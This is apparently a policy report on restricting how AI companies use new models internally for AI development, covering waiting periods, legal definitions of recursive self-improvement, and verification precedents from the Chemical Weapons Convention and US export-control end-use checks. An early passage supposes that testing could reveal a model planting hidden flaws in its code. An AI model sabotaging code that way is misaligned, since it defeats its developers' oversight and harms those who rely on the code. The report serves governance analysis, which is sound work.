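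The answer changes if the colleague copies the program on day 9, because the new model's work then enters AI development during the wait, even though nobody asked the model for AI development work. It also changes if the two planned the reuse from the start. Otherwise, staff could spend the whole wait using the new model to write useful code under other labels, then add it to the training system on day 15. Researchers would then lose much less than the *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days calculated earlier.

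A waiting period therefore needs two prohibitions. During the wait, staff may not ask the new model for work intended for AI development, even if they plan to use it only afterward. They also may not move the model's work from other projects into AI development. Once the wait ends, staff can freely reuse results they requested for other reasons.

If the wait is also meant for testing whether the model is trustworthy, the tests might show that it plants hidden flaws in its code. The program for finding duplicates would then still not be safe on day 15, and the company would have to find and check everything the model wrote during the wait. It could do this only if it had labelled the model's work at the time.

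A ban with no end date is harder to design. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so after a year of ordinary work with a restricted model, that model's output would be almost everywhere in a company's shared code. Permanently barring that output from AI development would force the company to maintain separate code for its products and for training, but allowing it would let the restricted model contribute indirectly to every successor. A standing ban therefore probably needs a cut-off, such as an exemption for general software that the company has used elsewhere for six months, though any specific number would be arbitrary.

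### How current texts draw the line

The California bills use the term "recursive self-improvement", which Focal News has described in two ways in its coverage of SB 27. On 7 December, it described a process "in which AI systems build more capable successors". A day later, it wrote of AI "that can improve itself without human intervention". Only the second description rules out human intervention, and that difference could change what the law covers. Both are journalists' paraphrases, and only the wording of the statute would bind a company.

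"More capable successors" suggests a test based on results, but leaves open how much of the work AI must do to count as having built the successor. "Without human intervention" makes autonomy decisive, so a company might escape the rule by having an engineer approve each change. The agent that rewrites its own tools fits the second description but not the first, because it improves itself without building a successor.

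The parts of SB 27 that restrict use seem to depend on narrower phrases. Focal News says the waiting period would apply to using new models internally "to train others". A strict reading of this covers a model that writes training data or scores another model's answers. A looser reading also covers help with training code, including the shared data loader. The state's separate power to restrict the use of AI "to automate AI research" is closer to a task test, and would cover choosing experiments even if the model had no part in the training.

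In AB 1, the definition of the term determines what a company has to assess and report, because the bill, as Mowshowitz describes it, treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. A definition that is too broad would create some unnecessary paperwork under AB 1 but could stop useful research under SB 27, so the same wording might suit one bill and not the other.

A federal proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, also relies on autonomy. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". Federal evaluators could also ask companies to estimate how much work AI completes without human review. These estimates would be useful for tracking trends, even if the line between reviewed and unreviewed work is fuzzy. They would be a poor basis for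 a prohibition, however, because a reviewer can approve changes without reading them.

Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Legislators need that distinction if they want stricter safeguards only for the most autonomous research, but an end-use restriction on all AI development requires distinguishing AI development of any kind from the rest of a company's work.

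MIRI's draft treaty has the broadest definition. Under *Article VIII*, Restricted Research includes improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Because this definition depends on the research's expected effect, inspectors can apply it before anyone trains a successor, but they have to predict what the research would achieve. The researcher's purpose doesn't matter, so the definition covers safety research that improves capability, as well as methods that make frontier models cheaper to run, even if they only lower customers' bills.

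Four further conditions in the article name fields of work: training methods that are decentralised or suit consumer hardware, AI paradigms other than machine learning, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of better ones. Some of this work has little to do with frontier models. The drafters included it partly because it could make the treaty harder to verify, for example by letting people train models on ordinary computers that inspectors don't track.

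In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's plan for such a treaty. They say the restrictions should be as narrow as possible, with explicit exemptions for safe, narrow AI such as self-driving cars. But Article VIII is worded broadly, so much would depend on how the treaty body interprets it. That body would sort Restricted Research into Banned and Controlled classes, and Controlled research could continue under monitoring.

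The EU's AI Act exempts models that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow, because scientific research has to be the only reason for both training the model and using it. A model that also helps develop a product would not qualify.

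The act does not define scientific research, so Apollo Research looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. REACH distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions at laboratory scale, from research aimed at developing a product. By that standard, most AI development at a company that sells its models would fall outside the exemption. Apollo Research acknowledges that the European Commission could interpret scientific research more broadly, to include very large projects like the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

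The word "sole" would weaken a prohibition. If a law forbade using a model for the sole purpose of AI development, a company could avoid the ban by also having the model answer some customer emails. The prohibition should apply whenever AI development is a substantial purpose of the use, and only the exemptions should require a sole purpose.

### An exception for safety research

Safety research often changes how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This technique grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. An exemption for research with a safety purpose would have covered it, even though it was one of the most commercially valuable training methods of its time.

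Companies would also have an incentive to apply the risk mitigation label too broadly. For example, a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one fits both risk mitigation and research and development, two of the reporting categories that Data Governance Signal lists for SB 27. If a company calls the project risk mitigation, it doesn't count against the bill's cap on computing power, and it helps the company meet any minimum that the state sets for reducing risks.

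A sole-purpose rule like the European one would prevent much of this. Apollo Research thinks scientific research could include work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it, and on models built for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But the rule would not exempt general-purpose models, including the Claude-based agents that did well at the supervision problem in April. If those agents are as useful for safety as that experiment suggests, an exemption that excludes them is much less useful.

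An exemption for particular projects would work better. The company would register a safety project before it started and could then use the new model for it during the wait. It could apply the results to tests and to safeguards for existing models, but could not use them to train a more capable model until the wait ended. Researchers could continue their work, and the company would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research. A 14-day wait would only briefly delay the benefit to the successor model. A standing ban could do serious harm, because the company might have to train its next model without a known safety improvement, so a regulator would need the power to exempt individual results.

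### The argument that it is all software work

Some sceptics doubt that any definition can work, because AI development consists largely of ordinary programming. The way people use the term "recursive self-improvement" lends this some support. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could "design even better machines". Salvaggio notes that people now tie the term to AI's growing capacity to write code without human supervision. Much of that code, such as code that repairs a storage system or tests a billing page, is not design in Good's sense. A rule that counts all of it as AI development would cover most of what an AI company does, while a rule that counts none of it would miss software that training depends on.

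The argument is sound for many individual requests. An instruction to fix a memory leak may look the same whether the program serves a bank or a training run. But some work is plainly AI development, such as choosing the settings for the next pretraining run or generating its data, so the unclear cases don't make the distinction impossible to draw. Whether software could recognise forbidden requests is a separate question about records.

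The more serious version of the objection, that a rule limited to clear cases would achieve little, seems to hold only if those cases take up a small share of research time. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to clear AI development and half to general software work, and a new model doubles the speed of both. Without a rule, the project goes twice as fast. If the company can use the new model only for the software work, the project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast, so the rule removes two-thirds of the gain. If clear AI development takes up only a tenth of the time, the project still goes about 1.8 times as fast, and the rule removes less than a fifth of the gain. The real share is uncertain and probably differs between companies.

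When a rule depends on a vague purpose, lawmakers often list clear cases of what is allowed and what is forbidden, and require people to ask about the rest. Tax authorities, for example, have to distinguish business expenses from private ones, and a US taxpayer can request an advance ruling on how the law applies to a planned transaction. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines a test of purpose with lists. A rule for AI could forbid uses such as generating training data and designing training experiments, allow uses such as customer support and drug research, and require companies to get permission for shared infrastructure, evaluations and work on inference.

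MIRI's plan already has some of these features. The treaty body would answer researchers' questions about what the definitions cover, and could change the definitions as conditions changed. Scher and colleagues add a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs that the treaty would still allow. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method in such a run as evidence of restricted research. A list of approved methods stays useful longer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new technique is off limits until someone approves it. The weakness is that a body with the power to change the rules will face constant pressure to do so.

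Permission also has to cover whole projects, because no regulator could rule on every request from AI agents that work around the clock. A company might describe a six-month project to improve its data loaders and receive one decision on the whole project. The regulator could attach conditions, such as barring the training staff from adopting the new loader until the waiting period ends.

In US federal law, leaving the details to a regulator has become riskier. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) goes too far in concluding from the decision that Congress must now settle definitions in the legislation itself. But if a federal statute restricted "recursive self-improvement"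 without defining it or clearly telling an agency to do so, companies could challenge the agency's reading in court. The decision does not directly affect SB 27, because California's agencies act under state law.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) similarly objects to a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. It says that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, and that the framework would leave a federal centre to develop them later with the companies it measures. As a warning, IST cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the government had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later. The criticism applies most to rules that take effect once a model reaches some level of self-improvement, and less to rules that name teams, systems and tasks, which can be applied without measuring self-improvement.

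The longer a restriction lasts, the more precise its definition also needs to be. During a 14-day wait, a regulator can treat every doubtful use as forbidden, because the company loses at most two weeks and would be unlikely to get a ruling sooner. Under a ban that lasts for years, a single doubtful category, such as using the model to make inference cheaper, could be worth billions of dollars, and companies would have a strong incentive to fight over it in court.

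## The permitted-purposes rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the largest working example of a rule based on purpose. Its 193 member states may make and keep toxic chemicals for medicine, industry and research, but not for weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants to check compliance. Whether a chemical is lawful can depend on its intended use, so the treaty's drafters faced a problem much like the one internal AI models pose.

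### Purpose as the test

Article II(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. This definition doesn't depend on a list, so it covers substances that nobody has invented yet. The nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018 wasn't on any of the treaty's lists at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon. The member states added agents of that family to the lists the following year.

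Intention would be a weak test by itself, because a government with 50 tonnes of sarin could always claim to be planning medical research. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, describes the types-and-quantities clause as an objective test that guards against this kind of abuse. Inspectors cannot observe an intention, but they can weigh a stock and consider what purpose would require that much. They can also consider the type of chemical, since a police force has a plausible reason to hold tear gas but not a nerve agent.

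Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and "other peaceful purposes",
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks,
- military uses that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling rockets with a poisonous propellant, and
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

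Article VI, titled *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each state the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. It also requires the state to ensure that everyone on its territory uses them only for those purposes. A private company is therefore accountable to its own government, which is accountable to the other member states.

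The duty in Article VI applies to all toxic chemicals, but routine inspection covers only those on three lists, called schedules, and some factories that could be converted to make them. The schedules serve only to guide inspection and, according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Such a broad definition can reach further than its drafters wanted. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged a woman under the American law that implements the treaty because she had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime, although the law's wording seemed to include it. A court might narrow a broadly worded AI rule in the same way.

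### Schedules and thresholds

The lists sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. In the table below, the Schedule 3 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The declaration thresholds for unlisted chemicals come from an NACWC summary, and the inspection counts come from the annual report by the OPCW (2025).

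| Category | A site must declare | The OPCW may inspect | Notice and maximum length | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | Nearly all production | Every declared facility | Agreed for each facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2, part B: precursors with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol | More than 1 tonne a year | More than 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours' notice, 96 hours on site | 42 for all of Schedule 2 |
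| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene | More than 30 tonnes a year | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours' notice, 24 hours on site | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours' notice, 24 hours on site | 137 |

For Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty adds a fixed quantity limit to the purpose test. The *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* allows a country to hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals combined at any time, and to acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The country may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and only in amounts that those purposes justify.

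Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the equipment may not be set up to run continuously. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it. One tonne of sarin could still kill a great many people, but the one-tonne ceiling rules out an arsenal on the scale of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that eight countries declared between them, whatever a government claims to intend.

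Routine inspections check purpose less closely for chemicals with more peaceful uses. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors must verify that nobody has diverted the chemical to a forbidden activity. At a Schedule 3 plant, their particular aim is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and they may see records only if the host government agrees that this would help. This pattern is an awkward precedent for AI because a general-purpose model has more peaceful uses than any chemical on the lists.

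### Thiodiglycol from declaration to inspection

Thiodiglycol is a solvent in some inks and a precursor of mustard agent, according to WordDisk's *List of Schedule 2 substances (CWC)*. Suppose an ink factory expects to use 40 tonnes of it in 2027. Under the treaty, this counts as processing because mixing the chemical into ink leaves it chemically unchanged, whereas turning it into another substance would count as consumption.

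Under the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, the factory's government must declare the plan to the OPCW by 2 November 2026, 60 days before the year begins. The declaration gives the plant's location and main activities, the planned 40 tonnes, when the work will take place, and its purpose, which is to make ink. If the factory later plans an extra batch, the government must declare it at least five days before work starts. A second declaration, due by 30 March 2028, reports what the factory actually did.

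The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) explains that declaration thresholds are a tenth of the inspection thresholds. A factory that used 6 tonnes would have to report it but would get no routine inspections. This one uses 40 tonnes, so it is open to inspection. The OPCW chooses dates the factory cannot predict and may inspect it at most twice a year. In 2024, the OPCW's Schedule 2 inspections took an average of 18 inspector-days each.

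After a briefing of no more than three hours, the inspectors choose what to examine. They may look at storage areas, pipes, the outside of reaction vessels, control equipment and waste handling. The treaty's *General Rules of Verification* also let them read relevant records and interview any staff, with a government representative present. Plant employees normally take the samples while the inspectors watch. Samples that need analysis elsewhere go to at least two laboratories. Sampling at such a site is meant only to check for listed chemicals that the factory has not declared, such as mustard agent in an ink factory where thiodiglycol is expected.

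To check whether thiodiglycol has gone missing, the inspectors rely mainly on records. Say that the factory started the year with 5 tonnes, bought 40, mixed 38 into ink and finished with 4. The amount unaccounted for is

5 + 40 − 38 − 4 = 3 tonnes.

The sales can then be compared with the recipe. If the ink is one-tenth thiodiglycol, 38 tonnes should have made 380 tonnes of ink. If sales and remaining stocks of ink add up to only 300 tonnes, another 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol need explaining.

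A gap might come from spillage, a faulty meter or diversion, so it gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach. If the factory cannot explain the gap, the inspectors record it in a confidential report. The OPCW's Director-General then asks the government for an explanation and, if doubts remain, must inform the Executive Council, which is made up of 41 member states.

Other parties' figures provide a further check. If the factory imported its thiodiglycol, the exporting country must also declare the shipment. The two declarations often differ for innocent reasons, and according to the WTO, the members agreed in 2008 on a common meaning of "import" to reduce such mismatches. But to hide a large diversion, the factory might need to falsify its books in a way that still matches a foreign supplier's accurate records.

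These checks test what a government has declared. According to UK government guidance (2016), an inspection essentially aims to verify that the site's declaration is accurate and that its activities are consistent with the treaty. Such an inspection does not cover a secret workshop elsewhere.

### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, and governments worried about military secrets. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, which lets the inspected state restrict what inspectors see but requires it to address their concern in another way.

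*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's Verification Annex, lets the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may also limit a laboratory test to reporting whether listed chemicals and their breakdown products are present, so that the result doesn't reveal a company's recipe. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

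Another technique is random selective access, in which inspectors choose only some of a site's buildings to visit. If a site has 20 buildings, one of which contains forbidden work, inspectors who visit five have a 25% chance of choosing the right one. If two buildings contain forbidden work, the chance of visiting at least one of them rises to about 45%. A single inspection that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of innocence, but repeated inspections would make hiding the work risky, provided that the inspectors can recognise it.

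### Challenge inspections

Any member of the treaty that suspects another of cheating outside its declared plants can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. According to a guide from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), this covers every American facility, declared or not. Under BIS rules, officials can seek a criminal warrant if the owner withholds consent. The rules also limit the inspection to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

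The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. After they arrive, it has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let them in. Meanwhile, the inspectors can photograph and search departing vehicles, subject to managed access, and take air and soil samples around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

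As of June 2026, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) also reported no such requests since 1997, and no requests for a formal investigation of alleged use.

States have suspected violations without requesting an inspection. The United States, for example, has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but has never asked for one. A likely reason is that a request is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused looks innocent, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in October 2025 that the organization's own staff "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, *Opening Statement by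 the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

Disuse has practical effects too. By May 2025, 51 members had still not named the airports or other points of entry where an inspection team could arrive. The right may still deter some cheating, but no one can measure how much. States have preferred ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom.

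### Where purpose proved hard to police

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which was gone by the following year. Its forces then attacked people with chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant and which is not on any of the treaty's schedules. A routine inspection of a Syrian waterworks would have found a reasonable quantity of lawful chlorine, and the purpose became clear only when the chlorine was used. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. They relied on samples, witnesses and the physical damage.

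The government had also hidden listed chemicals. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes an OPCW report that blamed the government for two sarin attacks in 2017, three years after its declared stockpile was destroyed. Syria had either kept some sarin or made more. The other members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

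An OPCW team had been questioning Syria about gaps in its declaration since 2014, so consistency checks did reveal that something was wrong, but they did not lead inspectors to the missing weapons. Inspectors found those only after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old government passed on information about undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). In March 2026, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the old programme (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

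The OPCW carried out 200 ordinary industrial inspections in 2024. No such inspection since 1997 is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. This might be because the inspections deter diversion or because cheats avoid declared plants. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many discrepancies inspectors found and resolved.

Riot-control agents such as tear gas raise a different difficulty, because whether they are lawful depends on how they are used. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but Article I(5) of the Convention bans its use "as a method of warfare". Members have to declare which of these agents they hold but not how much. An inspector can learn very little about the intended use of tear gas from a stock of it, since police and soldiers could want similar amounts.

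In 2024, Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine an incident in its Dnipropetrovsk region, and two laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected. But to establish that someone had used CS as a weapon, investigators also needed to know who had released it, where, and against whom.

The law-enforcement exception was also unclear about stronger drugs. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which act on the central nervous system. More than 120 hostages died. The treaty permits law enforcement "including domestic riot control", which suggests that police may sometimes use chemicals other than tear gas. Critics argued that such drugs are the wrong type of chemical for police work because nobody can control the dose each person inhales.

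The members settled the question in December 2021, when they voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to declare the aerosolised use of these chemicals inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia voted against. The decision came 19 years after the siege and didn't amend the treaty, but it made the rule easier to apply. An investigator now only has to establish that someone sprayed the drug, and can disregard the claim that it was for law enforcement.

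### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The material balance in the ink factory works because thiodiglycol has mass, so whatever enters the factory must still be there, have left in a product or have gone somewhere else. But a company can copy an AI model in minutes without reducing any stock, and knowing how many copies exist wouldn't reveal their purpose. Chips and electricity have physical limits, so some proposals measure computing power as a substitute for mass.

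Diverting a chemical also leaves less of it for lawful work. If the factory sends 3 tonnes to a weapons workshop, it has to buy more or make less ink. Using an AI model to improve training code takes up computing time, but the model is just as available for customer support afterward.

A laboratory may find chemical residues long after a plant has been cleaned, but the only trace of a model's answer is in the company's own records. The company could easily delete those records during a 108-hour delay before inspectors enter, unless it had to store copies elsewhere. The rule against searching people as they leave would be even less suitable for AI, since an employee could carry a model's weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

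Quantity can still reveal purpose in extreme cases, but it is a much poorer guide for AI models than for chemicals. If a company served customers $100 million worth of AI a day, and 500 of its researchers each used $2,400 worth a day, the median at OpenAI in October, the researchers would add $1.2 million, or about 1%. Ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide that increase. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop. That estimate covers experiments, not requests to a finished model, but it is another sign that valuable AI research can use little computing power.

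The clause's limit on "types" is easier to apply to AI than its limit on "quantities". A model that answers customers' questions does not need permission to edit training code, just as a waterworks does not need sarin. An AI rule based on teams and systems would rely on such permissions.

A less obvious difference is that the forbidden activity would look normal at an AI company. Staff at an ink factory might well notice weapons production because it would be so out of place, whereas AI development is an AI company's everyday work. During a waiting period, the same researchers would lawfully do it with the previous model, so an inspector who saw them rewriting a training program could not tell whether they were breaking the rule without knowing which model had helped. There would also be no victims to prompt an investigation, as there were in Douma.

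In one respect, a waiting period for AI is easier to verify than Syria's disarmament was. Inspectors in Syria had to search a country at war for hidden weapons, while a waiting period applies to a handful of known companies and, at first, to a model that exists in few places. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a worldwide ban on AI research, but they matter less to a rule about what a known company does with a known model.

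### What an AI rule could borrow

The convention's default is the most useful part to copy. Under the general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. An AI rule could likewise treat every use of a restricted model as AI development unless the company had registered that use for another purpose and its kind and amount fit that purpose. Inspectors would then not have to prove what a researcher intended. Honest companies would also have to justify their use, so this default best suits a short waiting period. It shouldn't decide criminal cases, where prosecutors would still have to prove guilt.

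Declarations of planned work would also suit AI, on a faster timetable. Annual reports are too infrequent for a 14-day wait, but a company could declare the permitted projects, teams and expected volume of use before training ended, then report actual use every day. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in a similar way. He argues that a violation would then mean either that the authorities misclassified the project or that someone evaded registration, which is harder to excuse.

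Inspectors could then look for inconsistencies, as they do in the ink factory. If a company registered the model for security testing by 40 people, they could compare that with its accounts, permissions and records, and interview some of the 40. A match would show that the declaration was plausible, but a company that writes both the declaration and the records could falsify both to match. The thiodiglycol supplier's books are valuable because the ink factory doesn't keep them, and an AI rule would also need records kept by someone other than the company being inspected.

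Managed access may be the easiest part to adapt, because software can screen records for forbidden requests and hide the rest from inspectors. The treaty's principle should still apply, so a company that withholds a record would have to offer other evidence that the record is harmless.

Challenge inspections should change the most. An AI inspector should be able to start an inquiry without an accusation from a government or a rival company. It should also make unannounced visits often enough that a visit implies no suspicion. For a 14-day rule, those visits would have to begin within hours.

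## End-use checks in export control

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each government responsible for how people on its territory use toxic chemicals. Export control puts much of the responsibility for how goods are used on the seller, who must find out what a foreign buyer wants an item for before shipping it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of commercial goods that also have military uses, and its officers sometimes visit the buyer afterward to check what happened to the goods. The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern.

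### Controls that depend on a known use

The Export Administration Regulations include a long list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter looks up the item and the destination to find out whether the sale needs a licence. Most commercial products are not on the list, and companies can usually ship them without a licence.

Part 744 of the regulations requires a licence for goods that could otherwise be exported without one if the exporter knows they are meant for certain uses. An ordinary pump that a dairy could buy without a licence, for example, needs one if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to make nerve agents. Other sections cover nuclear weapons, missiles and, for some countries, any military use. This is close to an end-use restriction on an AI model, since the need for a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the product.

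The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. BIS publishes warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. If BIS notifies an exporter that a particular buyer presents a risk, the exporter needs a licence regardless of what it believed before. An AI rule could adopt the same definition. A research director who gave a team access to a restricted model and deliberately avoided asking why they wanted it would count as knowing the reason.

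### One machine from application to visit

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a five-axis milling machine to a Chinese company that makes artificial hips. These machines can tilt as well as move in three directions, which lets them cut the curved metal surfaces of an implant. They can also cut parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges, so the more precise models are on the control list.

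The exporter applies for a licence and explains what the machine is for. For most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, it must also attach an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, which identifies the buyer and the intended use. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and may attach conditions to the licence. For example, it may require that the machine stay at the named factory, make only medical parts and not be transferred without American permission.

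Before deciding, BIS can order a pre-licence check to find out whether the buyer is genuine. An official might visit the factory and look at its products and existing machines. If the address is a rented mailbox, BIS can refuse the licence before anything has left the United States.

A post-shipment verification is a check done after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how both kinds of check work. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The specialist also asks the exporter for documents such as the licence, the invoice, the bill of lading and pictures of the product. An export control officer, usually one posted abroad, visits the buyer to confirm that the machine is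 there and is being used as intended.

The officer then recommends one of three ratings:

- Favourable means that the buyer is complying fully with the licence and the regulations.
- Unfavourable means that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user or place.
- Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or no one could find the machine.

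A supervisor makes the final decision, relying mostly on the officer's trip report. The Inspector General's auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that the tracking system lacked supporting records for 111 of them. For seven, the specialists could not find any documents, including the trip report.

### When a check fails or a government refuses it

After an unfavourable check, the specialist should put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead, which may become a criminal or administrative case. After an unverified check, the buyer goes on the same watch list, and the specialist can nominate it for the public Unverified List. That list names foreign parties whose legitimacy American officials could not confirm through an end-use check. Exporters may still supply these parties, but not under licence exceptions, and must get a signed statement from them before shipping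 goods that need no licence. The Entity List is harsher and can require a licence for every item subject to the regulations.

These consequences often come late or not at all. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 94 checks related to Russia or Belarus as unverified. Specialists never added 15 of the parties to the watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. Eight of the 94 checks led to an entry on the Unverified List. In one of the other cases, a company had not answered BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody submitted the nomination.

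Officers also need the host government's consent, since they have no power to enter a foreign factory. In China, they arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that China limited American access to places that had received controlled goods.

BIS toughened its response to such obstruction in October 2022. If a foreign government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can start moving the company to the Entity List. The number of checks that BIS approved in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023. The new policy probably helped, though China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during that period.

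Automatic penalties would also suit an AI rule, because an inspector could respond to a refusal without first proving a breach. But 120 days is more than eight times the length of Anthropic's wait. For a rule that lasts such a short time, the staff's access to the model would have to be suspended within hours of a refusal.

### How many checks take place

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) has the latest detailed figures for China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 174 post-shipment checks there in fiscal year 2024, against nearly 1.8 million exports, or about 0.01%. The export total includes harmless goods that no one would want to inspect, so the share checked is higher for sensitive goods. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) used a more informative measure and found that BIS had checked about 6% of the licences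 it approved for countries of concern.

BIS approved 642 end-use checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, but 99 of them remained open for months or years, including 23 that no one had carried out. Officers had made the visits for most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted the results for closure. As a result, BIS failed to open five investigative leads and left parties from 13 checks off the watch list. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the tracking system cannot send reminders.

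BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. That is a fair point about export control as a whole, which also relies on licensing, intelligence and criminal cases. But the auditors replied that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers use exported goods as intended, and the other tools do not make up for missed visits.

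Staffing is one reason for the low numbers. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS's enforcement arm had grown to 247 positions, and that BIS had asked Congress for money to hire 18 export control officers and almost 200 special agents. A House bill from July, the *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), would also station more officers abroad. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) called for better workforce planning and information sharing. Commerce agreed to plan for its growing workload but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026.

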